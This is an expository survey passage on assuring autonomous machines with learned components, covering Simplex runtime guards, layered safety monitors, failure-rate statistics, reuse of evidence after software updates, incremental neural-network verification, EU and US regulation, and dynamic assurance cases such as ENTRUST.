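Musau and colleagues tested a Simplex guard on one-tenth-scale racing cars. Twenty times a second, the software took the advanced controller's latest command and calculated a chain of boxes containing every position the car could reach in the next second, a method called reachability analysis. It had 25 milliseconds for each calculation and used any time left over to make the boxes smaller. If a box touched a wall, an obstacle or the predicted path of another car, the safety controller took over until the advanced controller's commands had looked safe for 1.5 seconds.

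In simulation, they tested three advanced controllers at various speeds, with and without obstacles, in one-minute runs. Adding up their results gives:

| Advanced controller | Runs with a collision, no guard | Runs with a collision, guard on |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network that steers from camera images | 41 of 60 | 12 of 60 |
| Program that follows a fixed path | 34 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Program that steers for the widest gap | 6 of 60 | 10 of 60 |

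The guard clearly helped the first two. With the gap-seeking program, all ten collisions happened at the lowest speed with fewer cars, a setting that had no collisions without the guard. Musau and colleagues do not explain this. The safety controller limited its car to 0.3 metres per second while the other cars drove at 0.5, so they may have hit it from behind, but the same limit caused no collisions in the other settings.

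The safety controller, a slower version of the gap-seeking program, was also unverified, so the experiment tested the switching rule without meeting SOTER's second condition. Looking further ahead eliminated the remaining collisions but put the safety controller in charge much more often. No finite look-ahead is always enough, since another car can swerve and leave no way to avoid a collision.

The neural network drove less when the guard allowed for more uncertainty. When the software treated its model of the car as exact, the network drove about 80% of the time. When it allowed for errors of 30% in the model's parameters, the share fell to 45%. When the car also had to estimate its position from its sensors, and the allowance for parameter errors was 45%, the network drove less than 2% of the time.

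### Trust in the simplest part

Bloomfield and Rushby describe two ways to assure machines with learned components. One is to make the components trustworthy through careful training, testing and analysis. The other, which they favour, is to trust the components as little as possible and rely on conventional guards. They argue that neither testing nor inspection can assure a large neural network, whereas a guard can be simple enough for engineers to understand completely.

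This simplicity also allows a stronger calculation. Multiplying the failure rates of two components is valid only if they fail independently. But an engineer may be able to argue that a simple guard contains no faults at all. Rushby, in *Trustworthy Self-Assembly*, uses a result that he and Bev Littlewood published in 2012, which amounts to:

P(system fails) ≤ P(main component fails) × P(guard contains a fault)

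If the main component fails once in 10,000 demands, and engineers are 99% sure that the guard is free of faults, the chance that both fail on the same demand is at most one in a million. This bound is the main component's failure rate multiplied by the 1% chance that the guard has a fault. Multiplying them is valid because a guard without faults works on every demand, including the hard ones. The bound covers only failures that the guard was designed to catch.

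A geofence suits this approach well. Any software can fly a drone confined to a fixed block of airspace, because a conventional guard can track the drone's position and turn it back at the boundary. Bloomfield and Rushby call such a machine assuredly guarded, because neither perception nor action in the guard involves learning. Designers can sometimes change the task to make such a guard possible, for example by running an autonomous shuttle bus on its own fenced track so that it does not need to recognise pedestrians.

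The guard for a self-driving car on an ordinary street also needs information about the car's surroundings. If that information comes from the car's neural networks, there is no assurance that the guard will protect the car. If such a guard had used the Uber software's predictions in Tempe, it would have approved the car's path until it was too late to prevent the crash.

### Does a monitor need to adapt to learning?

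Rueß claims that runtime verification, unlike testing and formal verification, needs no adaptation for learned components, and for learned control he is right. SOTER's decision module would be the same if the advanced controller were a neural network or a few lines of arithmetic. The radio-silence monitor also works unchanged on a lorry that learned to drive, because it uses only a clock, a radar distance and a deceleration.

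He is wrong about learned perception. A monitor checking that the lorry brakes for every pedestrian has only the list of pedestrians that perception supplies, so it cannot detect one that perception missed. To check the perception itself, engineers need something built for that purpose, such as the monitors of neuron values that caught errors only about twice as well as chance in the runway tests. Rueß describes monitors of this type in the same part of his paper, and they are adaptations to learned components in the ordinary sense.

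So the claim depends on whether a guard can measure everything in the property it checks with conventional instruments. These can measure position, speed, radio silence and battery charge, but they can't establish whether someone is a child.

### Layers of guards

A car could have its own conventional guard, such as a radar that triggers emergency braking. Bloomfield and Rushby see two drawbacks. First, its coverage is poor. One study sorted human drivers' accidents into 37 categories, and tests by the American Automobile Association found that existing emergency brakes did nothing against sideways collisions at intersections. Second, its interventions are crude. The main software might correctly recognise a cardboard box and decide to drive over it, but the guard would detect an unknown obstruction and brake hard.

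One reply is that accidents have many causes but only a few last-second remedies, essentially braking and swerving. A guard would then only need to pick the right remedy in time, without understanding the situation. Nobody has yet shown that a guard without learned perception can do this reliably.

Bloomfield and Rushby themselves propose adding a layer in between, as nuclear power stations do. There, a control system runs the plant, a limitation system steers it back when it nears the edge of its safe range, and a shutdown system stops it if that fails. In a car, the middle layer would be a second learned system, with different training data and perhaps different sensors, used only to detect danger. It might detect the box as an unidentified object and change lanes early, so that the emergency brake isn't needed.

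Multiplying the failure rates of the two learned systems would be misleading, as it was for successive camera frames, because some scenes are hard for any system. If each fails once in 10,000 demands, and one failure in a hundred comes from a scene that makes both fail, they fail together about once in a million demands, not the once in 100 million that multiplication gives. Bloomfield and Rushby see no feasible way to validate independence at the level that multiplication requires. Engineers also seem to keep finding new hard cases, however many they collect.

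The layered design survives this objection because the middle layer has a modest job. It must make emergency braking rare enough to be tolerable, and for that, moderate confidence in its independence is enough. The assurance still comes from the conventional guard at the bottom:

| Design | Strength of assurance |
|---|---|
| No guard | None |
| Conventional guard that uses the main system's learned perception | None, because it misses whatever perception misses |
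| Conventional guard that uses perception from several diverse systems | Weak |
| Conventional guard with its own simple sensors | Strong, for the hazards it covers |
| Diverse perception and a separate conventional guard | Strong for the same hazards, with fewer abrupt interventions |

For a car in a city, however, a simple guard covers only some of the hazards that matter. Layers reduce the number of abrupt stops, but they do not enable an emergency brake to detect hazards to the side. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) addresses this limitation directly by applying the Simplex idea to perception, with learned and safety components that cooperate. It responds to the same concern, that ordinary redundancy is vulnerable to faults that learned components share.

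### Guards in a convoy

Each lorry in a convoy sees only part of it, but a local monitor in each one can check string stability by comparing the lorry's dip in speed with that of the lorry ahead. Detecting deadlock at a four-way stop requires combining observations from all the cars, because each car can tell that it is waiting for another but not that the waiting forms a loop. Rushby expects self-integrating machines to need monitors composed from local ones in this way, and he presents constructing them automatically as a research goal.

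Messages also arrive late, and clocks differ. If the records show one lorry braking a tenth of a second before another, but their clocks may differ by two tenths, nobody can tell which braked first. A monitor for a federation therefore needs a third verdict, "unknown", alongside "satisfied" and "violated". Rueß asks for monitoring that can reason with uncertainty and incomplete observations. A guard must also act on them. If a follower's data doesn't show what the leader is doing, the safe course is to drop back.

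Guards can also conflict. In *SOTER on ROS*, Shivakumar, Torfah and colleagues (2020) simulated two delivery robots, each with monitors for three problems. If its battery was low, the safe response was to drive to the charger. If it was leaving the permitted area, it was to skip to the next destination, and if a collision was imminent, one robot was to wait for the other. A robot can't do all of these at once, so the programmers ranked them by hand, with collisions first and the battery last. That works for two robots with the same programmers, but machines from different makers might rank them differently, and each guard could then rely on the other machine to give way.

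The most serious problem is that a guard can protect one lorry by endangering the next. Suppose a lorry's contract limits its braking to 6 metres per second squared, but its emergency guard brakes at 8 because of a cardboard box. The lorry behind is then in the same danger as if the certificate were false, and the guard may cause a collision that would not otherwise have happened. The designers could limit the guard to 6, as ENSEMBLE limited the convoy software to 3.5, but the lorry would then need 13 metres more to stop for a real obstacle. Or they could publish a limit of 8, and the lorry behind would keep a longer gap. Either way, the contract has to cover the guard as well as the controller it restrains.

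### When stopping is not safe

Many guards fall back on stopping. The cases so far suggest that this is safe only if:

- the machine can stay where it stops, which rules out an aircraft in flight and makes a motorway lane a poor choice;
- whatever is behind it can stop as well;
- nobody depends on what it was doing, as a patient depends on a heart-lung machine;
- somebody can get it moving again, which became a problem in San Francisco when too many robotaxis asked for help at once.

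Rueß wants some machines to keep operating instead. His example is a robotic copilot that cannot hand over to the human pilot in an orderly way when the cockpit fills with smoke or the aircraft is damaged. It must keep flying and use the laws of flight and standard procedures to reconcile contradictory sensor readings.

This is a reasonable aim, but it removes the basis of a Simplex guard. Engineers verify the safe controller against a model of the aircraft, and damage makes that model wrong. The guard might then veto the only manoeuvre that would work, or approve a fatal one. Widening the model to include every kind of damage would probably leave the learned controller almost nothing to do, as a large allowance for error did in the racing cars. Several safe controllers, each verified for a particular type of damage, would be a better compromise. For damage that nobody foresaw, letting the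 copilot improvise may still be the best choice, but engineers could not assure its safety.

Letting a machine carry on rather than stop is easier to justify when it can check that its actions will leave it with workable options. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) observes that existing guards mostly check for immediate dangers such as collisions. Its framework checks whether a command would leave the vehicle able to finish its journey within its remaining budget and without entering forbidden areas. A machine with such a check could reject a turn that looks harmless but would later leave it stranded, and it would need to stop less often.

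### Guardrails for general-purpose robots

Robots increasingly run on foundation models, which are large, broadly trained neural networks that can turn an instruction such as "clean up the living room" into a plan. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that training such a model to be safe is not enough, because nothing then stops a bad decision from reaching the motors. Conventional guards on the motors are not enough either, since a collision check, for example, wouldn't stop a robot from putting a soft toy on a hot stove.

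One proposal uses separate monitors for perception, plans and movements, which feed two gates. A decision gate checks the plan and can reject it or prompt the user to clarify what they meant. An action gate then limits the robot's movements, whatever the plan. Every command must pass through the gates before it reaches the motors. Engineers can test and replace each part without retraining the robot.

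Their main example shows why the gates must work together. A robot is carrying a hot pan to the counter when a child walks towards its path. A rule against hot objects near children would reject the plan and leave the robot holding the pan, which is arguably the worst outcome. In the proposed design, the monitors instead widen the region around the child that the robot must avoid, from the usual radius of 0.3 metres to perhaps 1 metre. The action gate slows the robot, steers it round that region and has it put the pan down further away. The decision gate rejects the plan only if the robot cannot stay outside the region.

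This is a position paper, and the example is a thought experiment. In Bloomfield and Rushby's terms, the robot is also unassuredly guarded, because the guardrail has to recognise the child and the pan. Kim and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness: if the decision gate also uses a foundation model, it may share training data, and therefore some mistakes, with the model it checks. Large models are also slow, so the action gate may have to restrain the robot before the decision gate finishes.

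Separate guardrails are still well justified for hazards that conventional instruments can measure, such as excessive speed or force, because an action gate can limit these under any plan, including one that nobody anticipated. For dangers that depend on meaning, a guardrail is a second model that checks the first, and it is less useful the more often both models make the same mistakes.

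## Which evidence survives when a machine changes

When a lorry maker retrains its pedestrian detector, most of the maker's test results concern software no longer in use. Some results are still useful because the brakes and the radio have not changed, but relying on all of them would be reckless because the new detector may miss people whom the old one found.

### Five kinds of change

| Change | Example | What still applies | What needs new evidence |
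|---|---|---|---|
| Maker's update | A retrained pedestrian detector | Evidence about parts that the detector cannot affect | The detector and every result that relied on it |
| Reconfiguration | A follower switches to a longer gap after losing its radio link | Everything, if engineers checked that configuration beforehand | Configurations that nobody checked |
| Learning within fixed bounds | A lorry learns how its trailer brakes, within a range that its maker set | Proofs that hold for every value in the range | Measured performance, such as failure rates |
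| Open-ended learning in use | Rueß's robotic copilot relearns to fly a damaged aircraft | Evidence about hardware and guards, if their assumptions still hold | Almost everything about how the copilot flies |
| Change in the surroundings alone | A robotaxi's first winter in a city | Proofs that the code matches its specification | Failure rates, and the check that the requirements are right |

Reconfiguring a service built on a language model can matter even when the model's weights stay the same. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) counts the service's instructions, filters and routing as part of the assessed configuration, along with the weights. The paper recommends that every reliability claim name the version, the conditions of use and the changes that trigger a new assessment.

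In a federation, one maker's update changes the surroundings of everyone else's machines. If the leading lorry in a convoy gets new braking software, the follower's evidence may no longer apply, even though its own code hasn't changed. Contracts keep some of that evidence valid. As long as the leader still never brakes harder than 6 metres per second squared, the follower's calculation of a safe gap holds, so only the leader's maker has to check that guarantee again. The convoy's accident record is harder to reuse as evidence, because it reflects everything the old software did, including behaviour that no contract mentions.

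### How much testing a rare failure needs

Suppose a machine has run for n hours without a failure and nobody knows anything else about it. If every failure rate seemed equally plausible at the start, then

chance of another m hours without a failure = n / (n + m)

When m = n, this probability is one half, which Bloomfield and Rushby also give. So engineers would need a billion hours of failure-free tests to have even a 50% chance of another billion hours without a failure. Running day and night, that would take one machine around 115,000 years, or 1,000 copies more than a century.

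The standard for airliners is a billion hours, and cars may need something similar. Bloomfield and Rushby put the US rate of fatal accidents at a little over 10 per billion miles, or about one in every 3 million hours at an average of 30 miles per hour. They doubt that the public would accept self-driving cars that were only as good as that, or even ten times better. About 3,200 people now die on German roads each year, and they quote Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, as saying that even 320 deaths a year from driverless cars there would be a disaster. A target 100 or 1,000 times better than human drivers would be about as strict as the one for aircraft.

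Engineers can bound a machine's failure rate from the number of hours it has run without failing. A machine with failure rate λ gets through n hours without a failure with probability e^(−λn), which falls to 5% when λ = 3/n, so after n failure-free hours the 95% upper bound on the rate is 3/n. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) reported in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles autonomously. Even if none of those miles had included a fatal crash, the bound would have been 150 fatal crashes per billion miles, about 15 times the human rate.

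All of these calculations assume that the test conditions match those in service, that someone notices every failure, and that the future resembles the past.

### What prior confidence adds

Airliners reach their target because engineers also inspect the design until they are confident it contains no faults. Conservative Bayesian inference combines that confidence with a record of operation without failure, and uses worst-case assumptions for everything else. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, engineers who are 95% sure that a system has no faults, and then see it run for n hours without failure, can expect about 10n more failure-free hours.

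The calculation is short. If the system has no faults, it will not fail. If it has one, it fails at some unknown rate λ. After n clean hours,

chance of 10n more = (0.95 + 0.05 × e^(−11λn)) / (0.95 + 0.05 × e^(−λn))

Whatever the value of λ, this never falls below about 96%. Without the inspection, the earlier formula gives 1 in 11, or 9%.

However, the inspection accounts for nearly all of that chance, which would be at least 95% before any testing. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) explains why something like the inspection is necessary. An assessor needs evidence beyond a clean record to rule out pessimistic explanations for it, such as a fault that has not yet shown itself.

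This is a serious problem for learned components, because nobody can be 95% sure that a pedestrian detector has no faults when it is known to miss people. So this version of the method can support a simple guard, but not the network behind it. Other versions require only confidence that the failure rate is low, but for a network that confidence also needs evidence.

A failure weakens the case considerably. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) explains that after one failure, an assessor with only coarse prior beliefs may have to conclude that the software could be almost completely unreliable. An assessor with more detailed beliefs about the possible failure rates can regain confidence as successes accumulate.

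### Bootstrapping and Koopman's objection

A new product can enter service with evidence for only the first part of its life. If the first vehicles will drive 100,000 hours in their first year, the tenfold rule requires only 10,000 hours of clean tests. A clean first year then supports about a million more hours, and so on, until the fleet has driven a billion hours. Engineers call this bootstrapping. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) cites Bishop and colleagues' argument that the practice is inevitable, and notes that they offer a way to limit its risk.

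The safety researcher Philip Koopman objects to bootstrapping that relies only on tests and accumulating experience, because a company doing this puts vehicles on the road without good reason to think them safe and learns from what happens. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that Koopman accepts bootstrapping when it starts from justified prior confidence. They concede that early users face a greater risk. In the calculation above, the chance of a failure could be as high as 4% in the first 100,000 hours and 4% in the next million, so the risk per hour could be ten times higher at first. They consider this ethically sound because the risk is tolerable from the start and then falls.

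That reply is good for a well-understood guard but much weaker for a vehicle that relies on learned perception, because the prior confidence is missing. Nearby pedestrians also bear the risk, although they did not adopt the vehicle.

### A new version every month

Suppose a fleet of 1,000 vehicles runs 300 hours a month each, and the maker releases new software every month. Each version gathers 300,000 hours. If nothing goes wrong, the 95% upper bound is

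3 / 300,000 = 1 in 100,000 per hour

That is about 30 times the rate of fatal accidents among human drivers. To lower the bound to the human rate, the fleet would have to run one version for nearly three years without a fatal accident. A fleet of 20,000 vehicles, which Waymo hopes to have by the end of 2027, would need less than two months. But even that fleet would need about 42 years to reach a bound of one in a billion.

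Updates also change the argument about early users. If the old version's record does not count for the new one, each monthly release restarts the risky early period, and people on the road remain early adopters for as long as the releases continue.

The evidence for convoys is spread more thinly because ten makers give 100 possible pairings of leader and follower. If the 300,000 hours are shared evenly, each pairing gets 3,000 hours, which gives a bound of one in 1,000 per hour. An update by one maker changes 19 of the 100 pairings.

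Nevertheless, refusing to update would often be worse. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a statistical model by Bishop in which finding and repairing faults significantly improves long-run safety under plausible assumptions, even if the fleet keeps running after someone discovers a fault and some repairs are imperfect. A maker that leaves a known fault in place to protect its statistics defeats their purpose, which is to help keep the machines safe.

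### When old evidence still counts

Old evidence can support a changed machine in at least three situations:

- The change cannot affect the part that the evidence concerns. New route-planning software does not alter a brake test, provided that the architecture really keeps the two apart.
- The evidence covers the new version as well. A proof about a guard may hold for any controller that the guard restrains.
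- There are independent reasons to think that the new situation is no worse than the old one.

The last of these calls for judgement, because the reasons may be wrong. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) turns that judgement into a calculation for a car whose software stays the same while winter turns to summer. In the example, difficult scenarios make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, so the assessor is 90% confident that the car fails no more often in summer than in winter. For each season, the assessor is also 80% confident that the car fails in at most one scenario in 10,000. The method then finds the lowest confidence consistent with these beliefs.

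After 200 failure-free summer scenarios, the assessor can be 84.4% confident that the car fails in fewer than one summer scenario in 1,000. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises this to 89.9%, about as much as 120 more failure-free summer scenarios would. Each further winter scenario adds less than the last.

This is a sensible alternative to keeping or discarding the whole record. But it depends on the judgement that summer is no worse than winter, which a smaller share of known difficulties does not prove. Children may play in the street in summer, for example, and the car hardly ever met them in January. The same judgement would not help a car going from summer into winter. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work.

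For updates, engineers use change-impact analysis to trace what depends on the changed part. *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change* (2014) proposes that every piece of evidence carry a version number and a list of its inputs with their versions. Suppose a test of a lorry component's lifetime feeds into an analysis of how parts fail, which feeds into an analysis of how the whole lorry fails. If the maker replaces the component, software can find the outdated test and then both analyses that depend on it.

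*Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025) gives a more formal procedure. It first identifies which parts of the old argument can be reused, then works up from the evidence to find which claims have lost their support. It assumes that some claims do not depend on any model of the system and never lose support. If that assumption is wrong for a claim, the procedure will not detect that the claim has lost its support.

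Retraining is a particular problem because it can change every weight in a network at once. The analysis correctly marks everything that uses the network's output as affected, and in a self-driving lorry that may be most of the safety argument.

### Rechecking a changed network

For some neural networks, engineers can prove that no input in a given range produces a forbidden output. With incremental verification, they try to reuse that proof when the network changes.

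Li and Li (2025), in *MUC-G4*, do this for networks that engineers have compressed to fit on small computers. Each neuron in these networks either passes its input on or outputs zero. A solver splits the problem into cases according to which neurons are on or off, and shows that each case rules out the forbidden output. The procedure is:

1. For each case, find the smallest set of neuron states that is enough to rule out the forbidden output.
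2. After compressing the network, check whether each set still does so.
3. Search again only where it does not.

Li and Li tested two kinds of compression. The first rounded the weights of 45 networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft. At least 90% of the sets in every proof still worked, and rechecking was about 14 times faster on average than starting again. The second removed a fifth of the connections from small networks that recognise handwritten digits. Rechecking was about nine times faster on average, but in roughly one case in six, no more than a fifth of the sets still worked. In three cases, reusing the old proof took much longer than starting again.

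The largest of the digit networks had two layers of 100 neurons. Compression is also meant to preserve what a network does, whereas retraining is meant to change it, so there is less reason to expect an old proof to hold after retraining.

Engineers sometimes have a new question about an unchanged network, for example because the machine will work in a wider range of conditions. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) reuses what a solver has learned from earlier questions and gives conditions under which this is sound. Das, Ugare and colleagues report less encouraging results in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (2026). They studied a method that stores part of one proof as a template for others, using networks with seven layers of 200 neurons. If the questions involve very different patterns of active neurons, a template broad enough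 to cover them is usually too imprecise to prove anything. Their improved tool, which skips templates when it predicts they will not help, was on average only 1.13 times as fast as the previous template method.

These proofs answer narrow questions, such as whether changing a few pixels could make a network misread a particular digit. Nobody can fully define a pedestrian in terms of pixels, so even a much faster solver could not prove that a detector finds all pedestrians.

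### Learning inside a verified range

Engineers can also verify a range of possible networks in advance and confine learning to it. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, do so as follows:

1. Engineers choose a requirement, such as a minimum accuracy on the original task.
2. Software searches for a range around each weight, as large as possible, such that the network meets the requirement for every combination of weights within the ranges.
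3. Whenever training pushes a weight out of its range, the software moves it back to the nearest permitted value.

The guarantee then holds whatever data the network learns from, even if somebody chose it maliciously, but the software's estimate of what the network might do becomes looser with every layer. In a deep network, the early layers can end up with almost no room to change. The experiments used a small network for handwritten digits and ResNet18, a larger image classifier in which only the last layer could learn after the first task.

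The requirement is also tested on a sample of images. For 95% confidence that a network meets it, the accuracy measured on N test images must exceed the required accuracy by a margin of √(3/(2N)). The margin is about 4 percentage points for 1,000 images, and reducing it to 0.1 points takes 1.5 million images. This check is useful for preventing a network from forgetting what it has learned, but it is far too imprecise to bound the rate of rare failures.

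Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SafeAdapt*, apply the method to a program that learns to act. In one test, it crosses a frozen lake, drawn as a grid of squares, without falling into a hole. It then has to learn a second lake with the holes in other places. For each square beside a hole on the first lake, the software lists the safe moves, and it permits only weights for which the program always chooses one of them. Results on the smallest lake, averaged over ten training runs, were:

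| Training on the second lake | Safe crossings of the first lake afterwards | Second lake learned |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 10% | 100% |
| Penalty for changing important weights | 60% | 100% |
| Only verified weights | 100% | 100% |

An updated machine can be worse than the old one. In the first row, the program had learned its new task perfectly but was almost certain to fail at its old one.

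The proof does not cover the second lake, where nothing stops the program from falling into holes while it learns. The proof also requires a complete list of dangerous situations, which is easy to write for a lake of 16 squares but impossible for a motorway. On the largest lake, which had 64 squares, the restricted program did slightly worse on its new task.

A Simplex-style guard doesn't require such analysis of the network. As Anisimov and colleagues point out, it can hide the fact that the network has forgotten how to behave safely, but engineers can count how often the guard steps in and investigate if the number rises.

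Verified ranges might still be useful between companies. *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* (2026) describes a cryptographic proof that an updated network differs from an approved one only in permitted ways, without revealing its weights. A lorry maker could then show that a lorry's software was still within the approved limits while keeping the design secret. The limits would need their own safety proof, since a small change in the weights can have a large effect on behaviour.

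### What the law requires

The European Union's new machinery rules, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), are due to apply from 20 January 2027. They cover machines such as warehouse robots but largely exclude road vehicles, aircraft and tractors, which have their own laws. According to the European Parliament's official summary, *Regulation on machinery products*, an independent body must assess safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour".

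None of the regulation's 38 definitions explains "self-evolving". The term could mean only machines that keep learning after sale. A blog post by Cristal Standards (2025) argues that it also includes networks frozen at release, because their behaviour evolved during training. If so, a maker could not avoid the independent assessment by freezing the network. That reading seems strained, and a blog has no authority to settle the question, but makers need an answer soon.

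The regulation defines a "substantial modification" as a physical or digital change after sale that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan, and that creates a new hazard or increases a risk. The change must also make certain kinds of further protection necessary, such as guards that require changes to the safety control system. An update that the manufacturer planned is therefore not a substantial modification, however large.

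The EU's AI Act of 2024 defines a "substantial modification" as an unplanned change that affects a high-risk system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Under Article 43, such a change requires a new conformity assessment. For systems that keep learning, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented in the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications.

Most of these duties are not yet in force. Amendments to the Act took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, gives the new dates for high-risk systems as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* explains that most of the Act no longer applies directly to machinery,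 and that the European Commission must instead write the relevant requirements into the machinery rules, with effect from 2 August 2028.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a predetermined change control plan together with a medical device. Congress authorized this in December 2022, and the FDA issued its final guidance on plans for AI devices in December 2024. In the plan, the maker describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. It can then make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

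The European and American rules thus favour changes that the maker can describe beforehand. This suits learning within fixed bounds but is a poor fit for open-ended learning, because a maker can plan for a machine to learn without foreseeing what it will learn. The rules also concern changes to the product itself, so an update to one warehouse robot would not count as a modification of the robots around it, even if they had to behave differently as a result.

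### Freezing, testing and releasing

Most makers can avoid these difficulties by retraining only in the laboratory, then freezing, testing and releasing each new version. The main advantage is that each version gathers more evidence. If 1,000 lorries run the same version, their 300,000 hours a month all count towards one bound on its failure rate. If every lorry learns separately, each soon has its own version with only 300 hours of operation a month, and the bound rises from one failure in 100,000 hours to one in 100 hours.

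Makers can also release a version in stages. Fifty vehicles would gather 15,000 hours in a month, enough to bound the failure rate at one per 5,000 hours. That is poor evidence about fatal accidents, but the staged release could expose a common fault before the other 950 vehicles receive the new version.

Certification can slow this cycle down. *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019), which draws on interviews with people who work on certified software, reports that vendors reuse as much evidence as they can after minor changes and negotiate with evaluators over how much is acceptable. It concludes that current certification practice is incompatible with frequent releases. It suggests evaluating products continuously, so that successive versions differ less and more of the evidence carries over.

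With one release a year, the fleet of 1,000 would gather 3.6 million hours on each version, enough for a bound of about one in 1.2 million per hour, but a dangerous fault could remain on the road for months. It makes sense to repair such faults at once and save other improvements for less frequent releases.

Freezing works less well for a federation, because each maker can freeze only its own machines. A convoy may have a new combination of versions on any day, even if every lorry in it has stable software. The makers could agree on common release dates, which would give each combination more time on the road, but they would also need a way to release urgent repairs between those dates.

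## Keeping the assurance case current

A convoy can acquire a new combination of software versions overnight, while the assurance case behind it still describes the old one. Continuous assurance is the attempt to keep the case and the machines in step. Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, use the term for assurance that spans design, operation and later changes to the system. It covers several activities that are easy to confuse:

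| Activity | Example in a convoy | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring the system | Software records that the leader braked at 6.4 metres per second squared | Nothing in the case |
| Updating confidence in a claim | The maker becomes less sure that the leader never brakes harder than 6 | The standing of one claim |
| Rewriting the argument | Engineers raise the guaranteed limit to 6.5 and recalculate the safe gap | The case itself |

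Monitoring does not require an assurance case. Updating confidence in a claim requires someone to have already linked the data to it. Rewriting the case is the hardest of the three to automate, because it requires understanding why the evidence supported the claim.

### From runtime certification to dynamic safety cases

Rushby (2008), in *Runtime Certification*, argued that well-made critical software fails mainly when an assumption behind it turns out to be false. He therefore wanted engineers to state those assumptions explicitly and have software check them during operation. He wrote the core of a case as a theorem:

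A₁, …, Aₙ, S ⊢ R

If the assumptions A₁ to Aₙ hold, a system with design S meets requirement R.

Some assumptions are hard to check. In August 2005, a motion-sensing unit on a Boeing 777 near Perth restarted with two faulty accelerometers, although its restart procedure assumed at most one would be faulty. The autopilot then responded to essentially random data. Rushby concedes that no monitor could have tested this assumption directly, because it is often impossible to tell which component is faulty.

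Which claim the monitor checks also matters. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe while other tanks still held plenty of fuel. The computer in charge was generating correct commands for the fuel pumps, but a fault prevented it from sending them. Its detailed requirements were wrong, so a monitor that checked them would have reported no problem. Rushby suggests checking something more directly related to the danger, such as whether the pumps run at least once an hour.

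He did not want runtime checks to replace assurance at design time, and he said that certification was ultimately a human judgement. Japan's DEOS project, which began in 2006, worked on a similar problem for systems that are never finished. Its process has a fast loop for responding to failures and a slower one for accommodating new requirements. Both loops refer to an assurance case, which records an argument and the agreement of the people affected.

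Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli introduced the dynamic safety case in 2015. Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, describe it as a general framework of principles and activities, including regular updates of confidence in a system's safety while it operates. Habli then helped develop a method that generates such cases automatically.

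### ENTRUST

Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues (2017) call this method ENTRUST in *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases*, and designed it for software that reconfigures itself. One of their two examples is an underwater vehicle that surveys the ocean with three sensors. The vehicle can change its speed and switch each sensor on or off. For every 10 metres it travels, it must take at least 20 sufficiently accurate measurements and use at most 120 joules on them. If several configurations meet these requirements, it should choose the one that best balances energy and speed. If it finds no such configuration within two seconds of a change in a sensor, it must stop.

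ENTRUST has seven stages:

1. Engineers model the controller, the vehicle and its surroundings. They leave blanks for quantities they don't yet know, such as how fast each sensor will be working.
2. They use a model checker to verify the controller, for example that it cannot get stuck and that it always stops the vehicle when time runs out.
3. They enter this evidence in a ready-made argument pattern, which also has blanks. The pattern uses Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a widely used way of drawing assurance cases as diagrams.
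4. They assemble the controller, which runs the verified models directly, so nobody has to translate them into code.
5. They deploy the vehicle.
6. During the mission, the controller fills in the measured sensor rates, checks every configuration against the requirements and switches to the best.
7. It enters the results in the blanks of the argument, which completes the case for the current configuration.

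In one simulated failure, the third sensor slowed from four measurements a second to one. In its old configuration, the vehicle would have taken only 13 accurate measurements per 10 metres. The controller compared 147 combinations of sensors and speeds, then replaced the third sensor with the first and increased the vehicle's speed from 2.8 to 3.2 metres per second. Comparisons like this took less than 1.5 seconds on a laptop. The other example was a currency-trading system that chose among 64 combinations of web services in under two seconds. If it found no suitable combination in time, it placed no orders.

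*Using Models at Runtime to Address Assurance for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Cheng, Eder and colleagues, 2015) explains that checking can be easier at runtime than in advance, because many quantities that are open at design time have definite values once the system is running, which leaves far fewer possibilities to examine. Even so, ENTRUST's checking time grows exponentially with the number of sensors or services, and Calinescu and colleagues consider their version suitable for up to hundreds of configurations.

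ENTRUST fills in blanks in the argument but never changes its structure. It assumes that the vehicle itself is sound and that the requirements are right. If 20 measurements were too few for the mission, every new version of the case would contain the same mistake. The tests used simulated failures, and neither system was in real service. ENTRUST is good evidence that software can keep a case current while a machine switches between configurations its engineers anticipated, but it does not address a machine that learns something new.

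### An inspection robot in a nuclear store

Abeywickrama and colleagues also want to cover later changes to the system. Their example is a wheeled robot that visits four points in a nuclear storage facility and measures the radiation at each. Software called the safety wrapper sits between the navigation software and the motors. It lets the robot patrol at full speed while radiation is low, slows it above one radiation threshold and halts it for retrieval above a higher one. Outside patrol mode, it ignores the operator's commands.

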